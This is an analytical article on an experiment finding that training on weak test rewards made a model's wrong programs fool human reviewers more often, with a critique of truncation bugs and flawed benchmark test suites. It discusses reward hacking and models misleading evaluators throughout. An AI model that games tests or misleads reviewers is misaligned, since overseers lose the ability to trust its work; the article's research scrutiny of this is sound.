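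Wen and colleagues write that the line "would cause out-of-bound exceptions", which would crash the program. But position −1 is valid in Python and means the last item in the list, so the program instead takes change from the customer at the back of the queue. With the queue "50 25", the clerk has no change for the first customer, so the right answer is "no". The program uses the second customer's 25 as change before that customer has paid, and outputs "yes". The reviewers were right to reject the program and had found the right line, though the error there causes a wrong answer rather than a crash.

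The trained model's program avoids this mistake. It checks separately that the first customer has a 25, and it checks that `i-2 >= 0` before looking two places back. But its rule for a customer with a 100 still depends partly on what the previous one or two customers paid with, when it should depend only on what is in the till. Someone would have to work through a queue by hand to see that this is wrong. The reviewers wrote five tests and approved the program after it passed all of them.

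Avoiding such slips is an improvement in itself, since they are real errors. But reviewers had been using them as a quick sign that the rest of the program was wrong, and training removed that sign while leaving other errors in place. The same could happen with any reviewing shortcut that works because careless mistakes tend to occur together.

### Whether two easy tests explain the result

Training rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and reviewers wrote easy tests of much the same kind, so a model that got better at passing the first would also get better at passing the second. The results therefore don't require the model to have learned anything about human reviewers, although the phrase "predict and hack" suggests that it did.

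It would not even need to write a new kind of wrong program. Suppose there are only two kinds. Crude ones fail on simple inputs, and reviewers approve 10% of them. Subtle ones fail only on harder inputs, and reviewers approve 60%. If $s$ is the share of wrong programs that are subtle, the reviewer false positive rate is

$$f = 0.6s + 0.1(1-s).$$

With $s = 0.40$ this gives 30%, and with $s = 0.75$ it gives 47.5%. These invented numbers nearly reproduce the measured rise from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though neither kind of program has become more convincing. The two-test reward would cause this sort of shift because it rewards subtle programs but not crude ones.

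This kind of selection could also explain why there were fewer obvious slips. Small inputs quickly reach the ends of a list, so two easy tests would catch many indexing errors. Selection could even explain some of the added complexity, because a program that handles more cases usually needs more branches.

Wen and colleagues could test this with the verdicts they already have by looking only at wrong programs that pass the two easy tests. If reviewers approved these equally often for both models, a change in the mix of wrong programs would be enough to explain the result. If they approved the trained model's more often, something else about the programs must have changed, and readability would be a good candidate.

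A later experiment gives some support to selection. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models on 250 basic Python problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. One version of each model earned its reward from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from a separate set of about a hundred per problem. Before training, Zhang sampled programs from the models to find the problems where wrong programs passed the original tests. Training later rewarded wrong programs most on those same problems, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in the main model.

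Zhang then looked at 11 recurring errors that had earned reward. For 9 of them, the untrained models' programs that passed the weak tests gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' programs did. This suggests that weak tests mostly let through mistakes the models were making before training. The analysis was exploratory, unlike the correlation, which Zhang had registered in advance.

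But in Zhang's experiment, the share of the main model's rewarded programs that failed the larger test set barely grew, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. In the APPS experiment, reviewers approved many more wrong programs after training. The APPS problems were harder, the model was several times larger, and the reward used the easiest tests in each suite. Any of these might explain the difference. Zhang's study also had no human reviewers. It makes selection a plausible source of the APPS model's wrong programs, but it doesn't show that selection caused the whole rise in approval.

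If selection fully explains why reviewers were wrong more often, "learned to mislead" is a poor description of the trained model. The remedy would also change, because harder tests would keep many of the subtle programs from being rewarded, while training for readable code would not.

### Readability after training in later models

No later study has repeated the APPS measurements by comparing the readability of programs that current models write from scratch before and after training on tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, describes two possible causes of verbosity. Reward models trained on human ratings tend to favor longer responses, and a bias in GRPO lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. The researchers who found these effects did not study code quality directly.

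The closest measurements come from bug fixing, where researchers give a model a program with a known error and compare its changes with the smallest fix that works. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with a reward for correctness alone. They then counted how many fixes were correct, and how many of those were no larger than the reference fix. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

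| Model and language | Correct | Correct and minimal | Minimal, as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |

Verilog is a language for designing computer chips. In all four rows, the models fixed more bugs after training, but a smaller share of their correct fixes were minimal. In three of the rows, the number of minimal fixes also fell, so the smaller share can't be explained only by the models solving harder problems that led to larger changes.

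Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with newer models in *PreciseCoder*. They used GRPO to train models on programs with single-line bugs, with a reward for passing unit tests, and evaluated the models on 1,205 other programs. They also asked each model to fix programs that were already correct.

| Model | Fixes that pass | Edited lines that were needed | Lines edited per program | Correct programs left unchanged |
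|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 35.8% → 30.0% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 30.6% → 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 36.6% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 49.8% → 43.2% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 31.1% → 26.9% |

Zhan and colleagues found that after training with a reward based only on unit tests, models rewrote correct programs more often, and a smaller share of the lines they edited were necessary. Their conclusion that such a reward teaches a model to edit more is broader than their results support, because the average edit got shorter in the two smaller models and only slightly longer in the largest. All three models also broke fewer correct programs than before, despite changing more of them.

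Zhu and colleagues measured complexity directly, which brings their study closest to the APPS finding. They trained a model with four billion parameters to fix bugs under several rewards. With a reward for correctness alone, the model's working fixes added an average of 0.677 points of cognitive complexity beyond the reference fix. When they also penalised unnecessary edits, the figure fell to 0.185, and the model fixed slightly more bugs. Penalising complexity as well as edit size did not help, and the figure was 0.769. The comparison does not include the untrained model, so it shows that the choice of reward affects complexity, but it doesn't show whether test-only training increased it.

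The same study found that commercial models wrote plenty of needless code. For a bug that needed a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 working fixes with very large edits from five frontier models, and 64.2% of the fixes added broad checks or fallbacks. Such code might well affect reviewers as the programs in the APPS experiment did, by looking careful about edge cases while giving them more to read. But developers train these models in many ways, so rewards for passing tests may not be the cause. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the added complexity by 26.6%.

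Evidence from larger projects is more favorable to current models. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) covers 6,728 successful patches that 18 models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers, but most of the extra edits were new tests (61%) or documentation (13%). Outside test files, the models changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers.

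To test whether the code itself was needed, Goel and colleagues removed each block of changes in turn, reran the project's tests, and counted the block as needed if a test then failed. They found that 88.7% of the models' code blocks were needed, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. The result depends on the tests, because a block can do something useful that no test checks. When they also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behavior in the same way as the developer's patch did, the developers' share was 4.5 percentage points higher than the models'.

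## The re-examination of the APPS experiment and the authors' reply

The trained model's dense, branching programs may have a cause unrelated to the reviewers. Chandna and colleagues read the training code that Wen and colleagues released and found that it cut off long problem statements before passing them to the model and capped every program at a fixed length.

They originally planned to extend the experiment, not critique it. The project began in 2024 during an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and they meant to replace the human feedback with feedback from an AI. While reproducing the question-answering half, they noticed that their trained models each picked one letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The released initial model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. These results made them suspicious, so they went through the code.

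Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can push a model towards misleading people, but they object that this experiment is poor evidence for it. They think much of the misleading behaviour may come from an unrealistic set-up, which would make it intended rather than unintended sophistry.

### Two length limits

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The configuration for the programming half allowed 768 tokens in total and reserved 384 of them for the program, which left 384 for the problem statement. The code dropped any part of the statement beyond that limit.

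To count the affected problems, Chandna and colleagues added an end marker to each problem description, shortened the text to 384 tokens and checked whether the marker was still there. It was missing in roughly 30% of cases. Their summary gives about 35% without explaining the difference. The higher figure may include example tests as well as the description.

Contest problems usually put the story first, then the input and output formats, then the examples, so a model that doesn't see the end of a statement may have to guess the input format. Suppose the ticket problem's statement broke off before explaining whether the list of notes starts with the number of customers. A program that assumed one format would misread the other. A program that checked for both would earn its reward more reliably, but it would contain a branch that nobody with the full statement would write. Chandna and colleagues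 suggest that missing text could have encouraged complex programs because the model tried to cover cases that the full statement would have ruled out.

The limit on output could have made programs denser. Generation stopped at 384 tokens, even in the middle of a line, and a program cut off there would usually fail to run or end before printing an answer. Suppose the model can write the same solution in either 350 or 450 tokens, and each version would pass the two easy tests 80% of the time if complete. The short version has an average reward of 0.8 and the long one 0, so training makes the short version more common. A model can often shorten a program by dropping descriptive names, comments and helper functions, all of which help a reviewer.

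The two limits could together have produced both of the readability changes that Wen and colleagues measured, without any pressure from human judgement. The output limit would explain why the trained model used fewer helper functions. It explains the higher cyclomatic complexity less well, because shortening a program doesn't by itself add decisions, but missing parts of problem statements could explain the additional branches.

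The output limit could also have raised the reviewer false positive rate without making any complete program more convincing. The released code does not include the fine-tuning step that produced the initial model. That model may have learned to write incomplete programs if the step truncated long reference solutions, or programs too long for the limit if it didn't. Reviewers would easily reject a program that broke off halfway, and later training would make such programs rarer because they seldom earned reward.

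A simple calculation shows how common these programs would have to be. Let $u$ be the share of the initial model's wrong programs that were unfinished. Suppose reviewers rejected all of those and approved the rest at the same rate as the trained model's wrong programs, 47.9%. The initial model's false positive rate would then be

$$(1-u)\times 47.9\%.$$

This equals the measured 29.6% only if $u$ is about 0.38. To explain the whole rise, nearly four in ten of the initial model's wrong programs would have had to be unfinished. That seems unlikely, because reviewers' explanations describe faulty logic. Nobody has published how many were unfinished, but one in ten would account for about 3 of the 18.3 points.

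### How much truncation explains on APPS

On APPS, Chandna and colleagues only measured text lengths and checked the initial model's accuracy. They did not retrain a programming model with longer limits or run a human study. They had a tight academic budget, and each of their long-context runs on the question-answering task needed about eight A100 GPUs, a type of data-centre chip, for three days.

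Chandna and colleagues also write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if problems with the limits accounted for most of the programming effect, and that more analysis would help to rule this out. But in the version published for the ICLR 2026 conference, they call the bugs "themselves sufficient to threaten the validity of the conclusions". That is reasonable for question answering but too strong for programming, because they showed that the flaw existed but not that it changed the result.

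In the control with the full test suite, correctness rose and reviewers were misled far less often, which is good evidence that truncation was not the main cause. Wen and colleagues say they changed only the reward. If the length limits were the same, they didn't prevent the model from learning to solve more problems, and they weren't enough on their own to make reviewers much worse.

Truncation could still have made the two-test reward more harmful. A model that cannot see the end of a problem statement can often pass two easy tests with a partial solution, but it will rarely pass the full suite. On truncated problems, the two-test reward would therefore have kept reinforcing plausible guesses, while the full-suite reward would mostly have been zero. In that case, fixing either the reward or the limits would have reduced the effect, and the control cannot show how much of the effect depended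 on both.

Wen and colleagues report helper functions and complexity only for the main comparison. Measuring both in the control model's programs would be a useful check and would need no reviewers. If those programs had also become denser and more complex, the length limits would be a likely cause of the change in style. If they had stayed closer to the initial model's style, the two-test reward would be the better explanation.

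### The question-answering rerun

Chandna and colleagues did most of their experimental work on the question-answering task, in which a model picks one of two answers about a long story and argues for its choice. They found that the reward model never received the story, and that the model in training received only about the first 482 tokens of passages that average about 5,000. They used GPT-4o as a judge, and it classified about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as containing too little information to answer the question. Using the original settings and one of the two reward models, they reproduced the original pattern, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, asked for reasoning before the answer and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a change from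 about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the full story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not test whether this difference came from the new model or the new prompts.

This last run complicates their explanation. They write that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information, but by their own definition it had already disappeared while the information was still missing. The rerun better supports a narrower conclusion, that the model needed the story to learn to answer correctly.

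The rerun also had no human reviewers, so it couldn't have detected whether the model had become better at defending its wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have done so, because unintended sophistry doesn't require accuracy to fall. But a large gain in accuracy is very different from the original result, and it makes the original question-answering figures a poor guide to what happens when a model has the information it needs.

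The rerun has little direct bearing on the programming result. The question-answering reward model could not check an answer against the story, while the programming reward came from real tests, which any correct program within the output limit passed. About two thirds of the programming statements were complete, while roughly one in eight stories contained enough information. The rerun mainly gives reason to suspect that other settings in the programming half may have mattered too.

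### Flawed rewards and the word "unintended"

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues describe the training as "a standard RLHF pipeline". In their reply to the critique, they put more weight on the experiment as a "model organism", a model deliberately given some flaw so that researchers can study it. They say the flawed rewards were part of the design, because they wanted to see how a model trained under imperfect supervision would affect real people. In programming, they meant to imitate reviewers having little time to write tests.

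They also say that they never rewarded deception, asked for it in a prompt or fine-tuned the model on examples of it. The claim about the reward is clearly true on APPS, since a program could not get a higher reward by being hard to read or by fooling a person.

They argue more broadly that misleading behaviour is not intentional just because the reward that produced it had exploitable flaws. Nearly every practical reward has flaws, including reward models trained on human preferences and automatic measures such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text. If a flawed reward were enough, I-Sophistry would include almost any misleading behaviour that training produced. This is a good reason not to classify the APPS experiment by its flawed reward alone.

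Wen and colleagues applied a stricter standard to other people's work than to their own. They classified one earlier experiment as intended sophistry partly because its rewards were "designed to be hacked", and contrasted it with their own "standard, innocuous practices". But they also built the two-test reward by hand, and their reply describes some of their rewards as having "synthetic, deterministic flaws". The earlier rewards did differ in that they guided the model towards misleading behaviours the researchers already had in mind, such as flattery, while the two-test reward imitated how reviewers check programs. The APPS experiment therefore falls between an ordinary training run and a deliberately rigged one. Wen and colleagues say in the reply that intentionality is a spectrum and that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

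The reply is less convincing about truncation. It says that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning tools, including trlx, which this experiment used, and that the largest AI companies can afford to train on long texts but many others may not be able to. Some developers surely do train on shortened prompts, but that doesn't make it normal to lose the end of about a third of them. A developer who noticed could have left the long problems out of training at no extra cost.

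For question answering, Wen and colleagues defend withholding the story from the reward model as a way to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They cite earlier debate experiments in which the judges could not read the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. Without such help, a reward model can score only how persuasive an argument sounds. The reviewers in the study could read the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

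Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper by Wen and colleagues never mentions the missing stories or the truncation. This is slightly unfair about the stories. An appendix table in the paper lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model as the question, the answer options, and an answer with its argument. The list omits the story, though a reader could easily mistake the omission for shorthand. The same table gives the programming input as "problem", so only someone who read the code would have learned that many problems were incomplete.

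### What remains of the programming result

The exchange involves three separate questions: whether reviewers were misled, whether standard training causes this, and how large the effect is. The critique hardly affects the first. Truncation may have changed which programs the model wrote, but reviewers still approved programs that failed the held-out tests. The evidence that they did so more often after training is as strong as before, though it still comes from only ten reviewers. Even if a length limit caused the problem, a developer who trusted those reviewers would have been just as wrong about the trained model.

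Whether standard training causes the effect is much less certain. The programming half already used a handmade reward instead of one learned from ratings, and truncation takes it further from good practice. The question-answering half was supposed to provide better evidence, because one of its reward models was trained on ordinary human preference data, but the critics got very different results in that setting after their changes.

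Other researchers have treated the original result as more general than this. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how changes in reward can abruptly alter a model's behaviour, cites the question-answering figures from that setting, where approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. It presents this as an illusion "inherent in standard RLHF pipelines". The word "inherent" is hard to defend after the rerun, in which supplying the missing text, along with a new model and prompts, led to a large real improvement.

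None of this shows that standard training is safe. Chandna and colleagues say that optimising for human feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in production systems. Those cases involved feedback from users, which they distinguish from the ratings of annotators hired to judge a model's outputs. They doubt only that we can learn much from this experiment about how often training on annotators' ratings has the same effect.

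They also think the reported effects are probably much too large, because each flaw they found would tend to make a model more misleading. The rerun gives this some support for question answering, but nobody has measured the size of the bias for programming. Recruiting more reviewers for the same programs would not remove the bias.

Wen and colleagues could separately analyse their existing verdicts on problems whose statements fitted within 384 tokens. If both models failed about 100 of the matched problems, perhaps 65 to 70 would have complete statements. With that many problems, a rise of 18 points in the false positive rate would have a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 34 points, assuming independent verdicts. That would be enough to tell whether the effect had largely disappeared, but not to measure it precisely. The analysis also would not rule out an influence from truncation, because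 habits learned on incomplete problems could carry over to complete ones.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the programming experiment with new reviewers. A full replication would train models with both rewards, using length limits high enough to fit nearly every problem and solution, then give the programs to a larger group of reviewers.

A cheaper study could use the released trained model and the initial one, which Chandna and colleagues could download. Researchers could have both models write new programs from complete problem statements with a higher output limit, count how many of the old programs were unfinished, and ask new reviewers to judge the new ones. If the false positive rate were still much higher for the trained model, missing text and unfinished programs during generation could not explain the difference. Only retraining would show whether the limits had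 affected what the model learned.

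## When the hidden tests are wrong

A new study with more reviewers would still take its gold labels from the APPS tests, and a test suite can mislabel both wrong and correct programs. A **suite false acceptance** is a wrong program that passes every held-out test, as the total-only ticket program might. A **suite false rejection** is a correct program that fails because a test is wrong or too strict. For example, if the test-writer had put "no" as the answer to "25 25 50 50", every correct ticket program would fail.

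### How wrong labels change a reviewer's score

Suppose a model writes 40 correct programs and 60 wrong ones, and the reviewer approves 32 of the correct ones. The hidden tests catch 50 of the wrong programs and miss 10. The reviewer approves 20 of the 50 caught programs and 8 of the 10 missed ones. The approval rate is higher for the missed programs because a mistake that gets past a test suite is probably hard for a reviewer to find too.

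Suppose instead that the suite labels 60 programs as wrong, but 10 of them are correct. The reviewer approves 9 of those 10 and 15 of the other 50. The remaining 40 programs are correct and pass, and the reviewer again approves 32 of them.

| | Suite misses 10 wrong programs: measured | True | Suite rejects 10 correct programs: measured | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
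| Wrong programs | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong programs approved | 20 | 28 | 24 | 15 |
| **Reviewer false positive rate** | 40% | 47% | 40% | 30% |
| **Evaluation error rate** | 30% | 36% | 32% | 24% |

The measured false positive rate is 40% in both cases, so a researcher with only the labels couldn't distinguish a reviewer who approves 47% of wrong programs from one who approves 30%.

The size of the distortion depends on how many labels are wrong and on how differently the reviewer treats the mislabelled programs. Let $m$ be the share of wrong programs that the suite misses, and let $f_m$ and $f_c$ be the shares of missed and caught programs that the reviewer approves. Then

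$$\text{true rate} - \text{measured rate} = m\,(f_m - f_c) = \tfrac{1}{6}(0.8 - 0.4) \approx 0.07.$$

For false rejections, let $r$ be the share of programs labelled wrong that are in fact correct, $a$ the share of those that the reviewer approves, and $f$ the true false positive rate. Then

$$\text{measured rate} - \text{true rate} = r\,(a - f) = \tfrac{1}{6}(0.9 - 0.3) = 0.10.$$

Wrong labels do the most damage to the scores of reviewers who can tell good programs from bad ones. If a reviewer approved programs by tossing a coin, their measured and true rates would be the same on average, however bad the labels were.

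### When the errors cancel

A comparison of rates before and after training can still be valid when some labels are wrong, if the gap between the measured and true rates stays the same. The reviewer in the first example had a measured rate of 40% and a true rate of 47%. Suppose the trained model also writes 60 wrong programs.

| After training | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suite misses 10; reviewer approves 25 of the 50 caught and 9 of the 10 missed | 40% → 50% | 47% → 57% |
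| Suite misses 20; reviewer approves 20 of the 40 caught and 18 of the 20 missed | 40% → 50% | 47% → 63% |
| Suite misses 10; reviewer approves 30 of the 50 caught and 8 of the 10 missed | 40% → 60% | 47% → 63% |

In the first row the errors cancel exactly. In the second, training has produced more wrong programs that the tests miss, and the measured rise of 10 points is too small. This could easily happen when the training reward comes from tests, because such a reward favours wrong programs that tests tend to miss. In the third row the measured rise is too large, because the reviewer was already approving most of the missed programs and the approval rate for them had little room to rise.

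False rejections can raise the measured rate even when the reviewer has not changed. Suppose the reviewer's true rate stays at 30%. Before training, 10 of the 60 programs labelled wrong are correct, and the measured rate is 40%, as above. After training, 20 of the 60 are correct. The reviewer approves 18 of these and 12 of the 40 that are really wrong, so the measured rate is 50%. The rise is wrongly attributed to the reviewer, when it happened because the trained model solved more of the problems that have broken tests.

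If the number of false rejections stays at 10, a true increase from 30% to 50% appears as a smaller one, from 40% to 57%.

### Wrong programs that pass

Li and colleagues estimated how often wrong programs pass the tests in three problem sets: APPS, CodeContests (their own collection of contest problems) and HumanEval (164 short Python tasks that Chen and colleagues released). From each set they picked 50 problems for which one of their models had written a passing program, and they examined one such program per problem by hand.

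| Problem set | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | n/a |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These percentages are shares of the programs that passed, whereas $m$ in the calculation above is the share of wrong programs that the tests missed. Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs for a problem, 50 of them pass, and 30 of those 50 are wrong. The rate in the table would be 60%, yet the tests would have rejected 9,950 of the 9,980 wrong programs, or 99.7%. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, uses a measure closer to $m$. It treats a test suite as a classifier and reports the shares of known incorrect solutions that the suite rejects and of known correct solutions that it accepts.

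The 60% for APPS is probably much too high for a study with one program per problem. Li and colleagues sampled 10,000 programs for each APPS problem, so a problem far too hard for the model could count as solved if one wrong program passed the tests by chance. They note that sampling fewer programs tends to lower the rate. The estimate is also imprecise, since 30 wrong programs out of 50 gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%.

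"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" added tests to CodeContests by making small random changes to existing test inputs, such as raising a number by one or swapping two characters. A new input was kept only if 30 known correct solutions all gave the same output for it. Evaluation problems were dropped if they had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or if all their tests had the same answer, since a program that always printed "yes" would pass a set of tests whose answers were all "yes". The fall in the false positive rate from 62% to 4% therefore comes partly from removing badly tested problems, and the 4% represents only two of 50 programs. Even so, the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

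Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, similarly added tests to HumanEval with a tool called EvalPlus. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs per task, and the tool altered them to make more, which raised the average number of tests per task from under 10 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 14% of its programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. That is less than half of the 30% that Li and colleagues found on the same tasks, which makes sense because GPT-4 was a stronger model and had one attempt per task instead of 200.

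The extra tests also changed which model looked better. ChatGPT had led an open model, Phind-CodeLlama, 73.2% to 71.3%, but on the larger suite it trailed, 63.4% to 67.1%. A comparison between an initial model and a trained one could go wrong in the same way if one of them makes more mistakes that the tests miss.

More tests usually help. In *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that every model they checked scored lower as they used more of each problem's tests. But the choice of tests matters more than the number. Liu and colleagues cut their suites to about 16 tests per task, chosen partly because those tests had caught other models' wrong programs, and GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%.

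Official contest test suites have gaps too. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs submitted by people and accepted by AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. For each of 106 problems, they gave a coding agent (a language model that can write and run code on its own) the problem statement and one accepted solution, and the agent wrote test inputs to expose mistakes. It could not see the official tests or the programs being examined.

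One agent, Codex, exposed 589 accepted programs that were wrong, or 2.9% of the sample. Five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4%. These are lower bounds because neither count includes wrong programs that all five missed. The sample also covers only the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem.

The AtCoder figures are much lower than the APPS estimate, probably because contestants usually submit programs they believe are right and AtCoder runs its full official suite. Li and colleagues had to build CodeContests from incomplete tests, because the contest site Codeforces doesn't display long ones in full. The share of wrong programs among those that pass depends on who wrote them as well as on the tests, so the AtCoder rate can't be applied to programs written by a language model. *EvilGenie* reports that some wrong programs pass by using a rule of thumb that happens to give the right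 answer on every held-out test.

When Xie and colleagues reran the official tests on programs that AtCoder had rejected, the tests caught 93.6% of the logic errors. The agents' tests caught slightly fewer, between 91.9% and 93.2%. The two sets missed different programs, so running both would be better than replacing one with the other.

### Correct programs that fail

New tests need correct answers, which usually come from running a reference solution. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in the reference solutions to HumanEval, affecting 11% of the tasks. One task asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. Its reference solution is missing a pair of brackets and so rejects 31 December 1999. None of the original tests included a date that revealed this. A new test using 31 December 1999, with its answer taken from the reference solution, would have failed every correct program.

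The tests that made CodeContests stricter seem to have caused errors of this sort. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the listed correct solutions against the tests for the 122 evaluation problems with Python solutions. For 35 of them, at least some of the solutions failed. Some of these problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one. In others, a random change had produced an input that the problem rules out, such as a zero where the statement promises a positive number. Correct programs can behave differently on such an input because nobody wrote them to handle it.

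The 35 problems are 29% of the total, but this doesn't mean that the tests reject 29% of correct programs. A problem could have dozens of listed solutions and be included because a few failed.

Brown and colleagues also found that for 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a sister set to SWE-bench Verified, the tests could give different results when run twice on the same patch. A few of these cases involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that didn't sort the items passed only on some runs. In a reviewer study, the gold label for such a patch would depend partly on chance.

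Tests from software projects also cause false rejections because their authors wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

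| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the implementation that the problem doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the problem doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the problem statement, so a patch that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer fixed three bugs at once and wrote tests for all three, but the problem statement describes only one.

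The 59.4% figure applies to problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find broken tests. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, and the other 362 may contain more. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since broken tests can make its models look worse than they are, but anyone can check the printed examples against the public code.

A model can pass such a test without seeing it if it remembers the original fix from training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

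OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that advice and estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks). In a separate review with five engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1%).

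These totals include both tests that were too strict and tests that covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers chose poor coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The audit doesn't report how many individual patches received the wrong label, which a reviewer study would need to know. Even sound tests don't check everything a project's maintainers consider when deciding whether to accept a patch.

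### The likely bias in the APPS experiment

Wen and colleagues' published false positive rates for reviewers are probably too low for both models. There is direct evidence that APPS tests accept some wrong programs, but nobody appears to have measured how often they reject correct ones. Two common causes of false rejection are less likely on APPS. Contest tests compare outputs, so they don't normally depend on function names inside the program, and people wrote the APPS tests, so random changes to inputs should not be a problem. Some APPS problems may still have several right answers and tests that accept only one.

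If about 35% of programs passed the hidden test suite, as in Chandna and colleagues' test of the initial model, and 60% of those were wrong, then out of every 100 programs, 21 wrong ones would have passed and 65 would have failed. The suite would have missed 21 of the 86 wrong programs, or about 24%. If 14% of the passing programs were wrong, as EvalPlus found for GPT-4, the suite would have missed about 7%.

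The published rates also imply that reviewers approved very roughly 60% of the programs that passed. The table assumes they approved mislabelled programs from both models at that rate.

| Assumption | Initial model | Trained model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels are right | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |
| Suite missed 10% of both models' wrong programs | 32.6% | 49.1% | 16.5 points |
| Suite missed 24% of both models' wrong programs | 36.9% | 50.8% | 13.9 points |
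| Suite missed 10% of the initial model's and 20% of the trained model's | 32.6% | 50.3% | 17.7 points |
| 10% of both models' programs labelled wrong were correct | 26.2% | 46.6% | 20.3 points |

The rates could be off by several points, but the rise remains in every row. The measured rise could be too large or too small, depending on whether the trained model wrote more wrong programs that passed the hidden tests.

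Only extreme errors in the hidden tests could explain the whole rise in the reviewers' false positive rate. Even if every passing program from the initial model was wrong and every passing program from the trained model was correct, the rate would still have risen by about 8 points, given the same approval rate of 60%. For false rejections by the tests to account for the whole rise, about 60% of the trained model's programs labelled wrong would have to be correct, and none of the initial model's. The small number of reviewers and the truncated problem statements are more serious reasons for doubt.

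The false positive rate covers only problems that both models failed, so the two kinds of test error affect it differently. If a test is so broken that no correct program can pass it, both models fail and the problem is always counted. If a wrong program from either model passes, the problem is dropped, which leaves out some of the most deceptive wrong programs.

The finding that correctness barely changed is less reliable, because measured correctness includes wrong programs that pass the tests. Suppose 35 of every 100 programs from the initial model passed, five of them wrong, and 36 of every 100 from the trained model passed, ten of them wrong. True correctness would then have fallen from 30% to 26%. The trained model could just as well have written fewer wrong programs that pass, in which case its true correctness improved.

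The control with the full test suite is even more exposed to false acceptance. It was rewarded for passing suites with the same sorts of gaps as those that later supplied the gold labels, though for different problems. Training could have taught the model to write wrong programs that pass a typical APPS suite. Such programs would raise measured correctness, and a reviewer who approved one would be marked correct. The control probably did improve, and we could measure by how much with an independent set of stronger tests.

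### Checking the gold labels

An easy first step would be to run known correct solutions against the existing tests, as Brown and colleagues did for CodeContests. Hendrycks and colleagues supply 232,421 reference solutions with APPS, an average of 23 per problem. If several solutions to a problem fail the same test, that test is worth checking.

Researchers could then add new tests, taking the expected answers from several reference solutions instead of one, because reference solutions are often wrong. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes an attempt to generate tests for 32,500 contest problems. The attempt failed on 6.6% of the problems because all of their reference programs contained errors, and on another 5.9% because the programs' outputs did not agree well enough to provide an answer.

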